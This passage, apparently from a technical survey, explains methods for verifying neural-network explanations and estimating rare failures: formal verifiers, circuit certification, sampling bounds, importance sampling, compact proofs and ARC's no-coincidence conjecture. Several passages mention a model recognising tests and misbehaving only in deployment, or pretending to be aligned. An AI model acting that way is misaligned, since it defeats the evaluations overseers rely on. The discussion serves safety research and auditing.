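|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 208 s | 122 s |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,024 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s |
| Traffic signs | 1,024 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

Abstraction cut the time by 36 to 56 percent in these comparisons, so the 250-fold improvement on TaxiNet probably comes more from a different verifier and faster hardware than from abstraction.

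The number of parameters predicts these times poorly. The photograph classifier has about 4.2 million weights and the traffic-sign classifier about 0.6 million, yet the traffic-sign classifier took roughly ten times as long to explain. One reason may be that its free pixels could change ten times as much. For the photographs, ε was 0.001, which is a quarter of one brightness step if brightness runs from 0 to 1. On handwritten digits, raising ε from 0.007 to 0.012 doubled the time and increased the average explanation from 59 pixels to 219.

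Sampling is much faster but rarely finds a sufficient reason. Anchors, a popular sampling method, took about half a second to explain each digit, but only 25 percent of those explanations were sufficient even for these small changes. Only 3 percent of its explanations for the photographs were sufficient.

Another weakness of deletion is that each call depends on the answers to earlier ones. An explainer can't test all the features separately and free every one that passes. For the lender's applicant, property and income are each safe to free alone, but freeing both allows a refusal. FAME avoids this problem by using linear bounds. Suppose these show that a rival class trails by at least 5 points when nothing varies, and that freeing three pixels could reduce the gap by at most 1, 2 and 4 points respectively. The explainer can free the first two pixels together, because they can close at most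 3 of the 5 points.

Choosing the largest set of pixels that fits is itself NP-hard when there are more than two classes. Boumazouza and colleagues compared an exact MILP solver with a greedy method that repeatedly picks the remaining pixel that takes up the least room. In a single round, the greedy method was about ten times as fast, and its explanations were only six to nine pixels larger on average.

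On a convolutional classifier for traffic signs, VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX, took 185 seconds and returned explanations of 338 pixels on average. FAME took 7.4 seconds on an Apple M2 Pro processor and returned explanations of 322 pixels. When Boumazouza and colleagues then ran VeriX+ to guarantee that FAME's explanations were minimal, the total time rose to 138 seconds and the average size stayed at 322. Most of that time went into proving that no more pixels could be removed. On a fully connected traffic-sign network, however, FAME's explanations were larger than those of VeriX+.

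Another way to reach larger networks is to weaken the definition of an explanation. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports speed-ups of up to ten times on small fully connected networks. For larger convolutional networks, it changes the definition to allow for features that the verifier can't settle in practice. The explanation then depends on the verifier as well as the model, so a better verifier could give a different one.

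### Circuits with proofs

Hadad and colleagues applied deletion to circuits, using neurons or filters instead of pixels. They give the verifier a doubled network, or "siamese encoding", whose two halves share an input. One half is the full model, and the other is a copy in which every component outside the circuit is held at a constant value, here zero. The verifier has to prove that the two halves' scores for the correct class differ by no more than the tolerance δ everywhere in the region.

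With the lender's network, the full model's score is a + b − 1 and the score of the circuit {a} is a − 1, so they differ by b. If each feature of the applicant (1,1,1) can vary by 0.1 either way, b lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so the circuit is faithful for δ = 1.2 but not for δ = 1. A verifier that bounded the two scores separately, without accounting for a being the same in both, would allow a difference of up to 1.4.

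Hadad and colleagues ran the experiment on four small networks. For each network, they took at least 100 batches of three inputs and ran the same deletion procedure in two ways. The sampled version removed a component if the circuit stayed within the tolerance on the three inputs. The certified version removed it only if the verifier proved that the circuit stayed within the tolerance across a whole neighbourhood around them.

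| Network | Components | Sampled: time and size | Certified: time and size | Sampled circuits faithful throughout the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 filters | 0.23 s, 16.5 | 2,971 s, 19.2 | 46.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 0.31 s, 12.6 | 612 s, 15.8 | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.11 s, 28.9 | 991 s, 29.6 | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.01 s, 5.8 | 180 s, 6.8 | 9.5% |

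All the certified circuits were faithful throughout the region, but that follows from how the procedure built them. The percentages in the last column exclude the 1 to 5 percent of cases in which the final check timed out.

On CIFAR-10, certification took about 13,000 times as long as sampling. It averaged 41 seconds per filter, and each branch-and-bound call was limited to 45 seconds, so many calls may have ended without an answer. The procedure has to keep any component that the verifier can't prove is safe to remove, so some certified circuits may be larger than necessary.

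The results also depend on the size of the region and on the criterion. With ε = 0.005 for the digits, 46 percent of sampled circuits were faithful throughout the region, and certified circuits had 14.5 neurons on average. With ε = 0.05, no sampled circuits were faithful throughout, and certified circuits averaged 28.8 of the network's 34 neurons, so they explained very little. When Hadad and colleagues required only that the correct class keep half of its original lead over the runner-up, 73 percent of the sampled digit circuits passed at ε = 0.01, instead of 19 percent.

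Some tests varied the patch instead of the input. In these tests, the circuit's half of the doubled network receives the original image, while the full model receives any image from the neighbourhood and supplies the values of the components missing from the circuit. Certified circuits for CIFAR-10 took about 90 minutes each and kept 65.6 of the 72 filters on average. When checking CIFAR-10 circuits from simpler patching methods, the verifier ran out of time in 31 percent of cases.

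Hadad and colleagues searched for minimum circuits only in the digit network. Its 34 neurons can form 6,579 groups of up to three. A million neurons could form about 1.7 × 10^17 such groups.

### The distance to a language model

Qwen3-32B, the open language model whose neurons Cammarata audited, has about 32 billion parameters, 3 million times as many as the digit network and over 400,000 times as many as the largest model in the competition's vision-transformer benchmark. Frontier models may be even larger.

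The main obstacle is the difficulty of each call rather than the number of calls. Deletion over a million neurons would need a million calls, which would take less than 12 days at one second each, but a single call on such a model is far beyond current verifiers. Transformers multiply activations together, so splitting neurons into on and off cases doesn't make the network linear. Bounds also get looser as they pass through more layers, and Boumazouza and colleagues report that the gap between what is true and what FAME can prove widens with depth.

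Faster solvers could settle more of the calls that now run out of time and allow larger regions. Progress may also speed up if AI systems can keep building verifiers as good as Vibecheck. But a verifier needs a formal statement of which inputs to cover and what must be true of the outputs. For images, "no pixel changes by more than ε" at least describes a set of inputs exactly. Nobody has an equally exact description of all the prompts that mean the same thing.

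The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, illustrates the problem. One of its tasks is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden neurons sorts the lists into two classes. For each sentence, the benchmark uses the smallest box that contains the lists for a set of generated misspellings and paraphrases. The verifier has to prove that the classifier assigns the right class to every point in the box. But a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and many points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The proof also leaves out the language model, which does most of the interpreting.

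Bassan and colleagues explained a safeNLP classifier's decisions in 0.7 seconds. The explanations contained, on average, about 7 of the 30 input numbers, but they don't identify which words mattered.

The output side is even harder. To prove that a model never deceives, a verifier would need a formula that decides whether an answer is deceptive. A developer could use a second neural network as the judge, but the proof would then be about that network's verdicts, including its mistakes. Some narrower properties can be stated exactly, such as "no combination of these 200 word substitutions turns this refusal into an answer" or "the agent's next command never deletes this file". For these, solver speed is the main limit.

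## What sampling and estimation can guarantee

Verifiers can't yet handle a full language model, but anyone with access to one can run it thousands of times. If an auditor accepts a small share of exceptions and a small chance of error, those runs are enough to test an explanation, and the number needed doesn't grow with the size of the network.

### Sufficient reasons with exceptions

A **probabilistic sufficient reason** is a set of features such that, if they keep their values and the others vary at random, the output stays the same with probability at least 1 − ε. This is the local δ-sufficient reason described earlier, with the threshold written as 1 − ε instead of δ. From here on, δ is the chance that a test gives a misleading result.

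Allowing exceptions can make explanations much shorter. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) reports experiments on small networks that distinguish pairs of handwritten digits. A tolerance of 1 percent cut the average explanation from between 19 and 30 features to between 9 and 13, but the average time to find one rose from about half a second to between 28 seconds and almost six minutes.

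To test a candidate set, an auditor draws n random completions, runs the model on each and records the share that keep the output. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance that this share is wrong by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, n is about 18,450. If 99.8 percent of those completions keep the output, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the true share is at least 98.8 percent.

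The number of runs does not depend on the number of features or weights. For the set of 10 features out of 100 that would take billions of years to check by brute force, sampling gives an answer to within one percentage point after the same 18,450 runs. Increasing confidence by reducing δ to one in a million raises n only to about 72,500, but increasing precision to ε = 0.001 requires 1.8 million runs.

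The same arithmetic applies to monitoring. With 18,450 harmless conversations, a developer can measure a deception probe's false-alarm rate to within a percentage point. Measuring its miss rate to the same precision takes as many examples of real deception, which are much harder to obtain.

This is consistent with the theorem of Barceló and colleagues that no efficient method can estimate the number of approving completions to within a chosen percentage of the true number. The margin of error in sampling is a share of *all* completions. If one completion in 2^90 changes the output, a sample will almost certainly contain no such completion. The estimated share is then extremely accurate, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the set is strictly sufficient.

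### Why the search stays hard

There are about 17 trillion sets of 10 features out of 100, so being able to test one set quickly doesn't mean we can find the best one quickly. Removing features one at a time isn't reliable either, because local scores aren't monotone.

In *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) cite a proof that finding the smallest probabilistic sufficient reason is complete for a class that contains the whole second level. If P ≠ NP, no efficient method can even guarantee a reason within a factor of d^(1−α) of the minimum size, where d is the number of features and α is any positive number. Returning all d features is always within a factor of d of the minimum, so an efficient method can't guarantee much better than this useless answer.

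Sampling error also makes minimality harder to establish. If the threshold is 99 percent and freeing a feature lowers the true share from 99.05 to 98.95 percent, a test with a margin of error of one percentage point can't show whether the feature is needed. Bassan and colleagues list as an open problem how much error a guarantee of minimality can tolerate.

Blanc and colleagues get around the hardness results by asking for less. Their method works as follows:

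1. Start with an empty set.
2. For each remaining feature, use sampling to estimate how much fixing it would stabilise the output against random changes to the other features.
3. Add the feature that stabilises the output most, fix it at its current value, and repeat until the set reaches a chosen size.
4. Test the set on random completions. Return it if it passes, and otherwise report that the search failed.

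Stability is a better guide to which feature to add next than the share of completions that keep the output. Suppose a model has 100 features but computes x1 ⊕ x2. Fixing x1 alone keeps the output the same in half the completions, and so does fixing any irrelevant feature. A method that compares these shares can't distinguish x1 from the irrelevant features, and may add all 98 of them. Suppose instead that we measure stability by flipping each feature with probability 0.1. The output changes if exactly one of x1 and x2 flips, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Fixing x1 reduces this to 0.1, while fixing an irrelevant feature leaves it at 0.18. The stability test therefore selects x1, and then x2.

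Anchors, the sampling method mentioned earlier, uses the more obvious rule. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) compared Anchors with exact methods on decision trees and found that Anchors' explanations often included features the tree had not used in its decision.

For at least a share 1 − δ of inputs, the method of Blanc and colleagues returns a probabilistic sufficient reason whose size is at most polynomial in C, 1/ε and 1/δ, where C is the average size of the minimum strict sufficient reason over all inputs. This bound holds however many features the model has. For the lender's model, C is 1.5, because four of the eight kinds of applicant have a one-feature reason and the other four have a two-feature reason. The method avoids the hardness results because it may fail on some inputs, and because it bounds the size of a reason using the average over all inputs instead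 of the minimum for that input.

For C = 2 and ε = δ = 0.1, the steps of the proof give a polynomial size bound of more than 10^58 features, ignoring constant factors. The method may do far better in practice, but an auditor would have to rely on the final test rather than on this bound.

The theorem also assumes yes-or-no features and inputs drawn uniformly at random. For a language model, uniformly random inputs are gibberish, and a set of words that determines the output when surrounded by gibberish may not determine it in a real conversation.

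### What a clean test rules out

An auditor checking a safety claim often wants to know how rare a failure is, and may have seen none. If a failure has probability p, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After n tests with no failures, the auditor can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in a million at that confidence takes 3 million clean tests, and one in a billion takes 3 billion.

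Even a very low failure rate may be too high for a widely used model, which is why Bowman worried about rare changes of persona. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, the developer needs more tests than there will be uses. To be 95 percent confident that the chance of any failure in N uses is at most 5 percent, the developer needs about 60N tests with no failures.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so testing one answer per prompt can miss harmful ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. With 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For Qwen2.5-7B, the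 figures were 1.6 percent and 63.9 percent, so a test with one answer per request would have missed the difference between the two models.

These figures depend heavily on the judge, another model that classified the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would put about 63 percent of requests in the harmful group.

### When deployment differs from the test

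The 3/n rule applies only to the distribution of inputs that the tests came from. If no input is more than r times as likely in deployment as in testing, the failure rate in deployment is at most r times the rate in testing. With r = 10, 3 million tests without a failure support a limit of one in 100,000 on the failure rate in deployment.

An attacker can make r extremely large by repeatedly sending a prompt that the tests would almost never have included. Ordinary users can also cause large shifts. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Random tests are also poor at finding the worst case near a given input, which is why most of the circuits that Hadad and colleagues built from samples were unfaithful somewhere in a small region around those samples.

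A more basic problem is that a model may recognise tests and misbehave only in deployment. Its failure rate in testing would then be zero, and 3 billion clean tests would be no more informative about its behaviour in deployment than 300.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest a way around this. A developer could define a distribution wide enough to give every input the model might receive in deployment at least a tiny probability, then estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour on that distribution. The developer would have to define catastrophe so strictly that a well-behaved model couldn't meet the definition by accident on a strange input.

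A wide distribution makes r large. If r is 10^12, showing that failures in deployment are rarer than one in a million requires showing that they are rarer than 10^−18 on the wide distribution. Ordinary sampling would take 3 billion billion samples without a failure to show this, so the proposal needs a method that can estimate probabilities far too small to measure that way.

### Sampling where failures are likely

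*Importance sampling* draws answers from an altered model that fails more often, then corrects the estimate for the alteration. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer 10 percent of the time, and each of those answers is 100,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original. About 100 of 1,000 samples will be harmful. Each counts as 1/100,000 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate for the original model is 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need several million answers to measure this rate.

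Angell and colleagues used this method with altered versions of their five models. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. They checked these results against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is too few to confirm estimates of much smaller probabilities.

The weakness of importance sampling is that the altered model may produce only some kinds of failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this "under-coverage". Suppose a model has two kinds of failure, the second 1,000 times as common as the first, and the altered model almost never produces the second. Most estimates will then be about 1,000 times too low and will agree with one another, so nothing will seem wrong. If a failure of the second kind appears, its huge weight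 will make the estimate jump.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare events without altering the model. The method starts many answers and, as they grow, regularly moves computing time to the unfinished ones that look most likely to end in the rare event. The model's internal representations guide this choice, a modest use of internals that can help without anyone having to explain them. In tests on safety-related tasks, with both small and large language models, the method was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling.

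### Estimating probabilities from activations

Importance sampling has to find examples of the failure. Wu and Hilton wanted methods that could work even when nobody can find one. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function with 256 bits of output. Finding an input that produces a particular output is infeasible, but we can easily estimate the probability of that output as 2^−256 by treating the function as random.

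Wu and Hilton tested four methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model ranking a particular target token as the most likely next token, on random inputs such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. The target tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured these probabilities with 2^32 runs (about 4.3 billion), then limited each method to 2^16 runs (65,536).

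One of the methods, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the model's final activations on a set of inputs and splits each activation into two parts that are uncorrelated across the inputs. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

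All four methods did better than ordinary sampling, though one only barely, and the two that used importance sampling did best. The task was much simpler than anything a safety case would need. The input tokens were independent of each other, and the "behaviour" was a single token, which a developer could simply block. Wu and Hilton note that the behaviours people worry about probably involve long outputs or interaction with the outside world.

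Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, re-examined the same test and found a problem with its scoring. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in deployment. Without the adjustment, the importance-sampling methods often estimated the probability of the rarest events as exactly zero because they had found no examples. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest events.

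Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches the rare event in steps. It starts with a set of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, generates new ones at least as close, and repeats. If each step keeps half, 30 steps reach an event with a probability of about one in a billion. The new activations come from a distribution fitted to real ones, so the estimate can be badly wrong if the fit is poor at the extremes, as it was for some targets.

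Which method is best depends on how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. When the two errors counted about equally, the new method usually did best. When underestimates counted much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do best because it mostly overestimated. But a safety case can't treat its estimates as guaranteed upper limits for other models, because this tendency was observed only in three small ones.

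### Reading probabilities from the weights

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) planned estimator would work from a network's structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of how using structure can help. In the example, a catastrophe occurs only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes roughly 3 million samples, while observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10^18.

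The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Sampling can't easily show whether they are independent, because even two of them would hardly ever occur together in 3 million runs, so the evidence has to come from understanding the network.

ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read the explanation that provides this understanding. Only an algorithm has to be able to use it, so it could be as long as the network itself, and the argument that explanations must be short doesn't apply. ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that every network has such an explanation, no longer than a constant times its number of parameters. Given the explanation, an algorithm should estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling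 does in the same time, without relying on samples. In a more practical version, a second algorithm builds the explanation during training, using about as much computation as training does.

Matching ordinary sampling in every case is a modest enough goal that the hardness of exact counting doesn't rule it out. ARC hopes that a method that achieves this will do much better than sampling on trained networks, because these networks have more structure to exploit. This hope is related to ARC's no-coincidence conjecture.

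The best support for the principle so far comes from networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating the average output of such a network without running it on any input. The method starts with a formula for the distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. For example, if the inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the average ReLU output of about 0.4 mentioned earlier is exactly 1/√(2π), which can be calculated without sampling. The method tracks the average activations, how activations vary together, and more complicated relationships among three or more neurons.

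Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, the time their estimation method takes to reach a given accuracy grows with n, the width of the network, while the time for sampling grows with n². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the method were in some cases over 100 times as efficient as sampling. The advantage shrinks with depth, and with eight hidden layers the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

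The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about one in 5,695. Their method had a typical error of under 30 percent for probabilities around one in 570,000, and it remained better than the alternatives until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,695.

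The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects that if it could do the same for frontier models, developers could detect a model that was only pretending to be aligned, even if it behaved well on every training input. But the method works because random weights make the activations approximately Gaussian, so complicated relationships among many neurons hardly matter. Training can make some of these relationships important, and the method would need a way to determine which ones to track. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, and ARC expects the next step, following a network through training, to be much harder.

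In an early experiment, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network with layers of 8 neurons to imitate a random one with layers of 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the network being trained was no longer random. ARC's executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* that finding such explanations and using them to detect misalignment will be the main focus of the next six months, and calls the plan "an ambitious bet".

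## Whether checking an explanation is easier than finding one

A developer has to find an explanation only once, so a slow search might be acceptable if the result were quick to check. The developer, or an AI system working for it, could spend months of computing time on the search and then give the explanation to an auditor. NP-complete problems can be handled this way. Finding an assignment that satisfies a 3-SAT formula may take exponential time, but checking one takes a single pass through the clauses, and the auditor doesn't have to trust whoever found it.

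Explanations of neural networks only sometimes work this way, and it depends on what they claim.

### Why "every" makes checking hard

| Developer's claim about a network f | In symbols | The auditor's task |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit C gives the model's output on x | C(x) = f(x) | One run of each |
| Changing the features in A can flip the output | f(y) ≠ f(x) for some y that differs from x only on A | One run, on a y that the developer supplies |
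| S is a sufficient reason for x | f(y) = f(x) for every y that agrees with x on S | coNP-complete |
| Circuit C matches the model everywhere | C(y) = f(y) for every y | coNP-complete |
| No circuit with fewer than k neurons gives the output on x | C(x) ≠ f(x) for every smaller C | coNP-complete |

A claim about a single input is easy to check because the developer can hand over that input. A claim that something holds in every case is hard to check. One counterexample refutes it, but if it is true, no single example would convince the auditor.

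For simpler models, it can be easy to check that a sufficient reason holds for every setting of the free features. Barceló and colleagues showed this for perceptrons, where each free feature has one worst value regardless of the other features. The auditor can set all the free features to their worst values and run the model once. This shortcut fails in a network with hidden layers, where a feature's worst value can depend on the other features.

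Checking a global circuit is at least as hard as solving 3-SAT. Given any 3-SAT formula, we can build a network in which one neuron, p, computes the formula, and the network outputs 1 only if p is 1. The circuit that leaves out p always outputs 0, so it matches the network on every input if and only if nothing satisfies the formula. Finding a small global circuit is even harder, but an auditor who is given one still faces a hard problem in checking it.

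Which part of a minimality claim is hard to check differs between reasons and circuits. To show that {x2, x3} is a *minimal* sufficient reason for the lender's applicant, the developer can supply one refusal for each feature removed, (0,0,1) and (0,1,0). The auditor can then quickly confirm that neither feature is superfluous, but confirming that the two are sufficient is hard. For a circuit that explains one input, faithfulness is easy to check. Confirming that no smaller circuit would also be faithful is hard, because Adolfi and colleagues proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

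The developer could supply a proof instead of an example. But if all true claims of the "every" kind had short proofs that an auditor could check quickly, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. A verifier's record of its search is a proof, but it can be exponentially long. A particular network may still have a short proof, like the single pass of bound propagation that proved the claim about {x2, x3} in the lender's network. The practical question is whether understanding a trained network helps to find such proofs.

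### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a task simple enough to check by brute force. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92 percent of inputs.

The models all work in much the same way. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest number gets most of the attention, and the head then copies it to the output. Gross and colleagues used this explanation to write 102 kinds of proof that a model's accuracy is at least some value. These are four of them:

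| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 17 million inputs | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, but bound each part of the model separately | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The second method relies on attention being a weighted average. To cover the input (5, 20, 63, 11), it checks only inputs made from the largest number, 63, the last number, 11, and at most one of the others. If the model is right on all of those, it must also be right on the original input. Brute force takes about 4 million times as many operations, and the gap widens as inputs get longer. With ten numbers instead of four, brute force would need about 10^18 runs, while the shorter proof would need only about six times as many operations as before.

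The last row shows how a proof can lose accuracy. The worst case for one part of the model might occur when the largest number is 10, and the worst case for another part when it is 50. Adding the two worst cases gives a bound for an input that can't exist. The method in the row above reduces this loss by moving the average effect of the shared number from one part to the other before looking for the worst cases.

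These proofs separate finding from checking. Each relies on a general theorem that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any model with this architecture. The auditor checks the theorem once and then runs the calculation on the weights. The explanation helps the developer choose the calculation, but the auditor doesn't have to believe it, because if the explanation is wrong, the guarantee will be weak but still true.

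However, the guarantee covers only average accuracy. A proof of 95.3 percent accuracy allows errors on almost 800,000 of the 17 million inputs, although the models fail on only about 13,000. A claim that a behavior is absent would need a guarantee of 100 percent.

The larger obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless noise. A proof has to cover the worst possible values of whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose that each of 50 layers adds an unexplained error of up to 1 percent. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel and come to about 7 percent, but in the worst case they compound to 64 percent. Gross and colleagues met a similar problem even in these one-layer models when they simplified each of the matrices that determine attention. The individual errors were small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one,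 so the proof guaranteed nothing. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't compound.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging work in mechanistic interpretability, gives compact proofs the more modest role of grading explanations that researchers obtained by any other method. A better explanation should give a tighter guarantee from a shorter proof, so an auditor could use compact proofs to compare two rival explanations of the same small network, even if neither leads to a guarantee strong enough for a safety case.

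### A helpful and a hostile prover

In theory, an auditor could also check a coNP claim by questioning the developer. Complexity theorists showed around 1990 that someone with limited computing power can check any such claim, with only a tiny chance of error, by asking random questions of someone with unlimited computing power. But the known methods require answers that depend on exact sums over all possible inputs, which a developer couldn't compute for a large network.

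*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) adapts the idea to a more modest goal. Its classifier, Arthur, receives only a few features of an input, such as some of the pixels of an image, and either names a class or answers "Don't know". The features are chosen by one of two other programs: Merlin, which aims to make Arthur name the right class, or Morgana, which aims to make it name a wrong one. Arthur receives no indication of which program chose them.

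Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could develop a private code. Suppose every picture of a boat or an island contains both sea and sky. Merlin could send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would always be right, but a person couldn't tell from the patches why. Morgana prevents this by sending sky from a picture of a boat, which Arthur would mistake for an island. Arthur therefore learns to answer "Don't know" to patches of sea and sky, and Merlin has to send something that distinguishes a boat from an island.

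An auditor can measure two quantities on test data:

- **Completeness:** given Merlin's features, Arthur names the right class with probability at least 1 − ε_c in each class.
- **Soundness:** given Morgana's features, Arthur names the wrong class with probability at most ε_s in each class.

Together they limit how uninformative Merlin's features can be. The *precision* of a feature from an input is the share of all inputs containing that feature that belong to the same class. For two classes,

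average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)·ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)·ε_s/B),

where B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. If the classes are equally large, ε_c is 5 percent, ε_s is 1 percent and κ/α is 1, the average precision is at least 94 percent. If κ/α is 10, the guarantee falls to 85 percent. If it is 100, the guarantee is 44 percent, which is worthless, because features that carry no information about the class already have a precision of 50 percent.

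The guarantee therefore depends on κ and α. κ measures a property of the data that Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate with fruit and fish. One class has six pictures of a single fruit, each a different fruit, and one picture of six fish. The other has six pictures of a single fish, and one picture of all six fruit. If Merlin sends a fruit whenever it can for the first class and a fish whenever it can for the second, Arthur is right on 12 of the 14 pictures, and Morgana can fool Arthur on only two. But each fruit appears once in each class, so its precision is only 50 percent. In this example, κ is 6. Nobody can currently confirm that κ is small for a real dataset, and if any set of pixels counts as a feature, the only general upper limit on κ grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

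The number α measures how good Morgana is, compared with Merlin, at finding the features that Merlin uses. A weak Morgana makes Arthur look sound when it isn't. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that someone auditing a company's hiring system could bring their own Morgana, but they note that it would have to be as powerful as the company's Merlin. The auditor then doesn't have to check every completion, but does have to search about as well as the developer. This removes much of the hoped-for reduction in work, except on small problems. Census records with 14 columns have only 3,432 sets of seven columns, so Morgana can try them all.

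Experiments on handwritten digits and census data fit the theory. On pairs of digits, the measured precision was always above the guaranteed minimum, and the two were close unless Merlin could send only a few pixels. On the census data, Wäldchen and colleagues trained a classifier to accept only men and penalised Merlin for revealing a person's sex. They first removed marital status and family relationship, which are so closely correlated with sex that Merlin could have used them instead. When they ignored soundness, Merlin signalled sex in code, by sending education for men and working hours for women. When they required soundness of at least 90 percent, Merlin revealed the sex column. Under a heavier penalty, Merlin could no longer convey the person's sex, and accuracy fell to 45 percent.

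The method certifies a classifier built for the purpose, so it can't show why an existing language model gave an answer. It also shows only that features are informative about the class, not that they cause it.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC, which funded the work on compact proofs, hopes for a kind of checking weaker than proof. The conjecture behind this hope concerns reversible circuits, which are logic circuits that never give the same output for two different inputs. For a reversible circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) considers a polynomial-time program V that receives C and a string of advice π. It conjectures that some such V accepts every C with property P when given a suitable π of length polynomial in the size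 of C, while for 99 percent of random reversible circuits no π makes V accept. The version for neural networks, described earlier, has the same form. The developer would supply π, and the auditor would run V.

The property P would be an extraordinary coincidence in a circuit without any special structure. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that does too. We would expect about a thousand such cases, and the chance of none is roughly e^−1024, or 1 in 10^445. Some circuits, such as one that flips every bit, have the property for a reason. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has it for a reason, and that a short piece of advice is always enough to give that reason.

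Without the allowance for errors, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC also thinks is false. P is hard to check because any logical formula can be turned into a circuit that leaves the last n bits alone if the formula is true and flips them if it is false. This circuit has the property P if and only if no assignment satisfies the formula. With the allowance, V only has to detect structure that *could* produce the property.

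A dishonest developer could exploit this. Among circuits that leave the first n bits unchanged and otherwise look random, about 37 percent have the property by chance. V has to accept all of these, and since nothing obvious distinguishes them from the other 63 percent, it will probably accept many of those too. The developer could therefore choose a circuit with this structure and pass the check even though the claim is false.

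Progress has been limited. ARC researchers proved a similar statement about counting triangles in graphs, and others extended it, but ARC concluded that those settings were too simple to be interesting. In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC reports that when it generated small random circuits with the property P, it was obvious from looking at them why they had it. This is encouraging, but it may not hold for large circuits. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* (2025) proves that, given a further assumption, the conjecture implies a much stronger version of itself.

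The version for neural networks needs to be changed. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* defines the surprising property as none of the 2^n possible inputs making all n outputs negative. Each input has a 2^−n chance of doing so, so we should expect one such input on average. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37 percent of random networks have the property, and V can't accept all of those while rejecting 99 percent of random networks. Defining the property over only half of the outputs would make it rare enough.

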